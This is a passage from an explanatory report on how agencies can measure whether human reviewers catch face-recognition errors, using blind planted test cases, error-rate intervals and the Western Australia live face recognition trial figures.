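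The two cases call for different changes. In Maryland, better image review would have made no difference, because the reviewers had already reached the right answer. The district could have held the alert until the reviewers had finished, or sent the cancellation to everyone who had received the alert and required the principal to check its status before calling police. In Florida, the analysts could have stated their doubt plainly when they sent the picture, so that the officers knew before they met the student that the object might not be a gun.

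## Measuring whether the review catches errors

An agency that hides scores, blinds its second reviewers and demands independent evidence may still not know how many of the machine's mistakes its reviewers catch. The rate at which reviewers agree with the machine is a misleading measure of this, though it is the easiest to collect because the software stores both answers.

A reviewer's overall accuracy and her rate of agreement with the machine don't measure how well she catches its errors. Suppose a machine returns "same person" for 1,000 pairs of faces and is right about 980. A reviewer who accepts every verdict without looking is right 98 per cent of the time but catches none of the 20 errors. A second reviewer compares the faces and rejects 12 of the 20 wrong verdicts, along with 30 right ones. She lets through only 8 false matches, yet her accuracy is lower (96.2 per cent against 98)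 and so is her agreement with the machine (95.8 per cent against 100). Frequent disagreement is no better as a sign of quality, since a reviewer who rejected verdicts at random would also disagree often.

### What an audit should count

An audit must score the machine's right and wrong answers separately, which is possible only for pairs whose true answer the auditor knows. In the invented audit below, one reviewer judges 200 such pairs. The machine labelled all of them "same person", which is wrong for 60 pairs and right for 140. The reviewer records a first answer before seeing the label and a final answer afterwards.

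| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of wrong advice | 12 of 60 wrong labels | 20% |
| Rejection of right advice | 7 of 140 right labels | 5% |
| Changes for the worse | 5 of the 46 wrong labels she had rejected at first | 11% |
| Changes for the better | 18 of the 39 right labels she had not accepted at first | 46% |
| Inconclusive when the machine was wrong | 9 of 60 | 15% |
| Inconclusive when the machine was right | 14 of 140 | 10% |
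| Accuracy when certain | 90 of the 100 answers she marked "certain" | 90% |

Of the 12 false matches, she made seven before seeing the label and the other five by changing her answer after seeing it, so hiding the label would have prevented at most five. When answers are numbers, the weight of advice also measures how far a reviewer moved toward the AI's answer.

Inconclusive answers need their own rows because how an auditor treats them changes the other results. If the auditor left them out, the reviewer would have accepted 12 of 51 wrong labels, or 24 per cent. Scurich and Albright recommend asking examiners to rate their confidence in every judgement, which shows how well they can tell pairs apart even when they are reluctant to give a definite answer. The accuracy of the reviewer's "certain" answers also depends on the mix of pairs, so it would differ in a queue where wrong labels were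 rarer.

The auditor should then break down each measure by image quality and by demographic group, preferably both at once. If most pictures of one group were taken in poor light, comparing groups alone would not separate the effect of lighting from the effect of demographic group.

### Making a test case

An agency seldom learns from casework who was really in the picture, so it has to test reviewers with image pairs whose answers it already knows. A quality team could photograph a volunteer with a street camera, remove any pictures of him from a copy of the database, and search the copy. The first candidate is then someone else who resembles him as closely as the wrong candidates in real searches resemble their subjects. To create a correct match, the team leaves his picture in. Both kinds of pair go into the regular queue with ordinary case numbers. Because the look-alike is a real person,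 the team has to withdraw the pairs before anyone acts on the result.

The measured error rate depends heavily on how closely the wrong item resembles the right one. In the 2023 firearms test that Scurich and Albright analysed, examiners judged whether four bullets came from a certain gun, and none did. One bullet came from a plainly different type of gun, and only 1 of about 280 examiners matched it. The other three came from a gun that left similar marks, and 19.2 per cent of the answers about them were false matches. If the test had included only the easy bullet, the measured error rate would have been 0.4 per cent.

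About 48 per cent of the answers on the three difficult bullets were inconclusive. The company that ran the test accepted these as correct, partly because so many examiners gave them. Without them, 37 per cent of the remaining answers were false matches. Auditors of face reviewers can avoid part of this dispute by setting the scoring rules beforehand and using the known identity, rather than the majority's opinion, as the right answer. They will still have to decide which images were too poor for anyone to judge.

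Examiners knew they were taking that test, and some assumed that at least one bullet had to match. Declared tests can also be too easy. Gardner, Kelley and Pan found in *Latent Print Proficiency Testing* that a declared fingerprint test used high-quality prints and that test-takers thought it relatively easy. The best-known comparison of declared and secret tests dates from 1977. In that national study, cited in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, laboratories made more errors of both kinds on samples disguised as ordinary work.

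### Artificial weapons in airport luggage

Airports have planted test cases for years, because real bombs and guns almost never appear in bags. The method, threat image projection, adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag. The software records whether the security officer reports it, which gives officers regular feedback. At many airports, European rules require officers whose hit rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before screening bags again.

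Weapons added to X-ray images of baggage do not always look real. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 of these images. The screeners judged 34 per cent unrealistic because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would have put it, for example a gun on top of a small purse. They judged 65 per cent of images unrealistic when the weapon was added to loose items in a tray, and 8 per cent when it was inside a bag.

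Screeners at that airport detected 88 per cent of the planted weapons. They would probably detect fewer real ones, since the unrealistic images should be easier to spot. But the scores can still help identify the better screeners, because those who do well on planted weapons also tend to do well on certification tests. Any hit rate can mislead when used alone, because a screener could raise his by reporting more bags, whether or not they contained weapons. Similarly, an agency that counted only rejected false matches would reward face reviewers for rejecting every match.

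A similar problem could arise if an agency made poor test images by blurring good photographs with software. Reviewers might learn to recognise the artificial blur and become suspicious only of those pairs. In one respect, face review is easier to test than airport screening. An airport officer who can see the bag on the belt would notice if the screen showed a different one, so the software has to alter the X-ray of the actual bag. A face reviewer usually sees only pictures, so the quality team can prepare each test pair in advance and check that it looks real.

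### Secret tests in Houston's laboratory

The Houston Forensic Science Center has mixed made-up cases into its staff's real work since 2015, with a target of about 5 per cent of each section's cases. By the end of 2018, staff had completed 901 of them, all satisfactorily, and had recognised 51 as tests. The clues included handwriting too neat for a police officer, batches of consecutive case numbers, and a crowbar with fingerprints where nobody would hold it. The laboratory gives a coffee-shop gift card to anyone who spots a test and charges a dollar for a wrong guess. The scheme helps the quality team make the tests harder to recognise, but it has also made staff unusually alert to them, so they may have worked more carefully than usual.

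The fingerprint tests show why an audit should separate the machine's failures from the reviewer's. Gardner, Neuman and Kelley (2021), in *Latent print quality in blind proficiency testing*, examined 376 planted prints from 144 cases. Examiners made no false identifications. When the person who left the print was in the database, though, the search returned a list containing him only 41.7 per cent of the time. CSAFE's *Latent Print Quality in Blind Proficiency Testing* (2025), a summary from an American forensic statistics centre, breaks down the outcomes by a software rating of each print:

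| Print quality | Correct | Match missed | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 67.7% | 27.8% | 4.5% |
| Bad | 54.4% | 43.0% | 2.6% |
| Ugly | 31.0% | 52.4% | 16.7% |

Examiners missed only two matches when the right candidate was on their list. In nearly all the misses, that candidate was not on the list, so retraining the examiners would have achieved little. The breakdown also shows how much a single average would depend on the quality of the prints the laboratory happened to plant.

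*Blind testing in firearms* reports 51 planted cases from the same laboratory with no false identifications and no wrong exclusions. But examiners excluded only about a quarter of the non-matching pairs and called the other 74 per cent inconclusive, compared with 31 per cent of the matching pairs. Many of these inconclusive answers were probably reasonable, because the quality team had made some of the comparisons difficult on purpose. The laboratory counts an inconclusive answer as satisfactory if it is technically sound, so satisfactory results can still include many undecided comparisons. A face reviewer with the same pattern of answers would leave most innocent candidates neither accepted nor cleared.

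In Houston, two examiners had to agree on each result, so the published figures don't show how many mistakes the second examiner corrected. Requiring agreement may partly explain why Houston had no false identifications while examiners in the 2023 test had many. The bullets were also different, and Houston's examiners answered "inconclusive" more often.

Houston's experience suggests that a laboratory of its kind needs at least two full-time employees to run secret tests, although the materials for most sections cost little. The planted prints came from staff members whose fingerprints the laboratory had entered in the local database under false names. It presented the test cases as burglaries and other property crimes because its rules would have sent prints from violent crimes to state and federal databases. A face unit would need similar arrangements to keep its planted pictures out of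 other agencies' searches.

### How many test cases are enough

The reviewer in the invented audit accepted 12 of 60 planted wrong matches, or 20 per cent. Another 60 pairs would probably give a somewhat different figure. The 95 per cent interval, which allows for this variation, runs from about 12 to 32 per cent. Intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated audits. The agency can conclude that she accepts a worrying share of wrong matches, but not that she is worse than a colleague who accepted 9 of 60.

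If she had accepted none of the 60, her true rate could still be as high as about 5 per cent. A reviewer who accepts 5 per cent of wrong matches has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6 per cent, chance of rejecting all 60. A common shortcut for estimating this upper limit is to divide 3 by the number of tests, which gives 3 ÷ 60 = 5 per cent. To show that her rate is below 1 per cent, the agency would need her to reject all of about 300 planted wrong matches.

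Breaking down the results makes the uncertainty worse. Suppose the 60 pairs include 20 at each of three levels of image quality.

| Probe image | Wrong matches accepted | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| Slightly blurred | 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| Badly blurred | 8 of 20 | 40% | 22% to 61% |

The overall rate of 20 per cent describes none of these three rows well. She probably does worse on badly blurred images than on clear ones, but the results for slightly blurred images could fit either. Splitting each row again by demographic group would leave only a handful of pairs in each cell.

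At Houston's target of 5 per cent, a reviewer with 20 cases a week would see one planted case a week. If half the planted cases were wrong matches, she would need more than two years to reach 60. An agency can reach 60 sooner by pooling its reviewers' results, but 12 acceptances among ten people could mean that everyone errs occasionally or that two people accept everything. The simple interval assumes that each result is independent, so it is too narrow when a few reviewers, or a few very deceptive pairs, account for most of the errors. Houston's firearms examiners made no false identifications in 143 non-matching comparisons. If those results were independent, they would suggest a true rate below about 2 per cent, but many of the comparisons involved the same bullets and the same examiners.

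### Nine wrong alerts in Western Australia

Police in Western Australia tested live face recognition from 22 June to 31 October 2026. Cameras on or near marked vans compared passers-by with a list of people the police were looking for. Qazinform's *Facial recognition trial leads to 79 arrests in Western Australia* gives the force's figures for the first three months, and Western Australia Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* gives them for the whole trial. The police reported wrong alerts as a share of faces scanned, and the last column shows them as a share of all alerts.

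| Period | Faces scanned | Alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of scans | Share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three months | 905,117 | 209 | 8 | 0.0009% | 3.8% |
| Whole trial | 1,380,882 | 292 | 9 | 0.00065% | 3.1% |

Both percentages are correct. Someone walking past the cameras wants to know the first, which is about one wrong alert for every 153,000 faces. An officer who has just received an alert needs the second, since it shows how often alerts were wrong, about 1 in 32. The first figure would fall if police moved the vans to busier streets where nobody on the list ever went, but the alerts would be no more reliable.

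Infobae's *En medio de un debate sobre privacidad, Australia Occidental arrestó a 122* (2026) reports that Bill Rowlings, a civil-liberties campaigner, said the error rate would be known only once the 122 people arrested had been to court, and would be 50 per cent if half were not convicted. But a court can acquit someone whom the camera identified correctly. In the first three months, 36 of the 79 arrests involved outstanding warrants, for which the system only had to find the person named.

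None of these rates measures the human review. The force says officers check every alert before acting on it, taking into account the resemblance, the score and the conditions. Yet the police commissioner, Col Blanch, said that each of the nine wrong alerts led to a conversation with the person, and none to an arrest. If so, officers rejected none of the nine alerts when they looked at the pictures, and discovered the mistakes only when they spoke to the people. A conversation is a sensible further check, since the person can show identification. But it means that police stopped nine people whom a better review of the pictures might have spared.

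The police may also have dismissed other alerts on the screen without counting them as incorrect. They haven't published how many alerts they dismissed. The 122 arrests, 146 registered sex offenders identified, 10 welfare checks and 9 wrong alerts add up to 287, so at least five of the 292 alerts have no stated outcome.

The figures also don't show how many wanted people walked past undetected. The system immediately deleted the data of everyone who did not trigger an alert, which protected their privacy but made it impossible to check for misses later. Police could estimate the number of misses by adding volunteers to the list and having them walk past the cameras.

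Deleting the data also makes it harder to compare demographic groups. London's Metropolitan Police, which runs a similar system, reported that 8 of 10 false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, according to BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The force called this a very small sample and said the imbalance was not statistically significant, but that can't be checked without a count of the people scanned in each group. If everyone had the same risk of a false alert, at least 8 of the 10 would involve black people about 5 per cent of the time if half of those scanned were black, and less than once in 10,000 times if a fifth were.

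Before the trial, Western Australia Police Force's *Privacy Impact Assessment* (2025) promised reviews of false positive rates and independent audits. The force now describes the next step as an internal evaluation. Biometric Update's *Western Australia live facial recognition trial results* doubts that this evaluation will reach a different conclusion from the police, who have already presented the trial as a success. An outside auditor would need the individual alerts as well as the totals.

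### Records that an outsider can check

The Eurasia Review opinion article *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* argues that investigators and prosecutors need to see the original probe image, the candidate list, the search conditions, the reviewer's judgement and every later step that relied on the match. An outsider checking for the biases described in earlier sections would need somewhat more.

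| Record | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Original image, every edited version and the tool used | Whether the picture could support a comparison |
| Software version, threshold, database and date of each search | Whether the same search gives the same result |
| All candidates with ranks and scores, including failed searches | Whether someone selected a convenient result |
| What the reviewer saw, in order and with times | Whether the verdict or case facts came before her own judgement |
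| First and final answers, confidence, features compared and reasons for any change | Whether she followed the machine, and on what grounds |
| The second reviewer's answer and what he knew beforehand | Whether the second review was blind |
| Who received the result, what they did and any later correction | Whether a lead became an identification as it passed between people |

The software should save these entries during the review, because a reviewer who writes her reasons after an arrest already knows which reasons would justify it. Western Australia's police say they keep the details of an alert when an investigation or complaint requires them. If officers stop someone by mistake and that person never complains, an auditor might therefore have little to examine.

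Even a complete log cannot show that a match was correct if nobody establishes who was in the picture. A reviewer can study the face for four minutes, list six features and answer before seeing the score, and still accept the wrong person. A conviction isn't independent confirmation of a match that helped produce it. Rejected candidates are even harder to check because police usually stop investigating them.

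Logs of blind second reviews give a minimum number of errors even when the true identities are unknown. If one reviewer says "same person" and the other "different people", one of them must be wrong. Suppose two reviewers judge 1,000 pairs and contradict each other on 120. At least 120 of their 2,000 answers, or 6 per cent, are then wrong. The true figure could be much higher, because the log doesn't show when the same look-alike fooled both reviewers. Planted look-alikes can reveal such errors, provided they are as deceptive as the ones in real searches.
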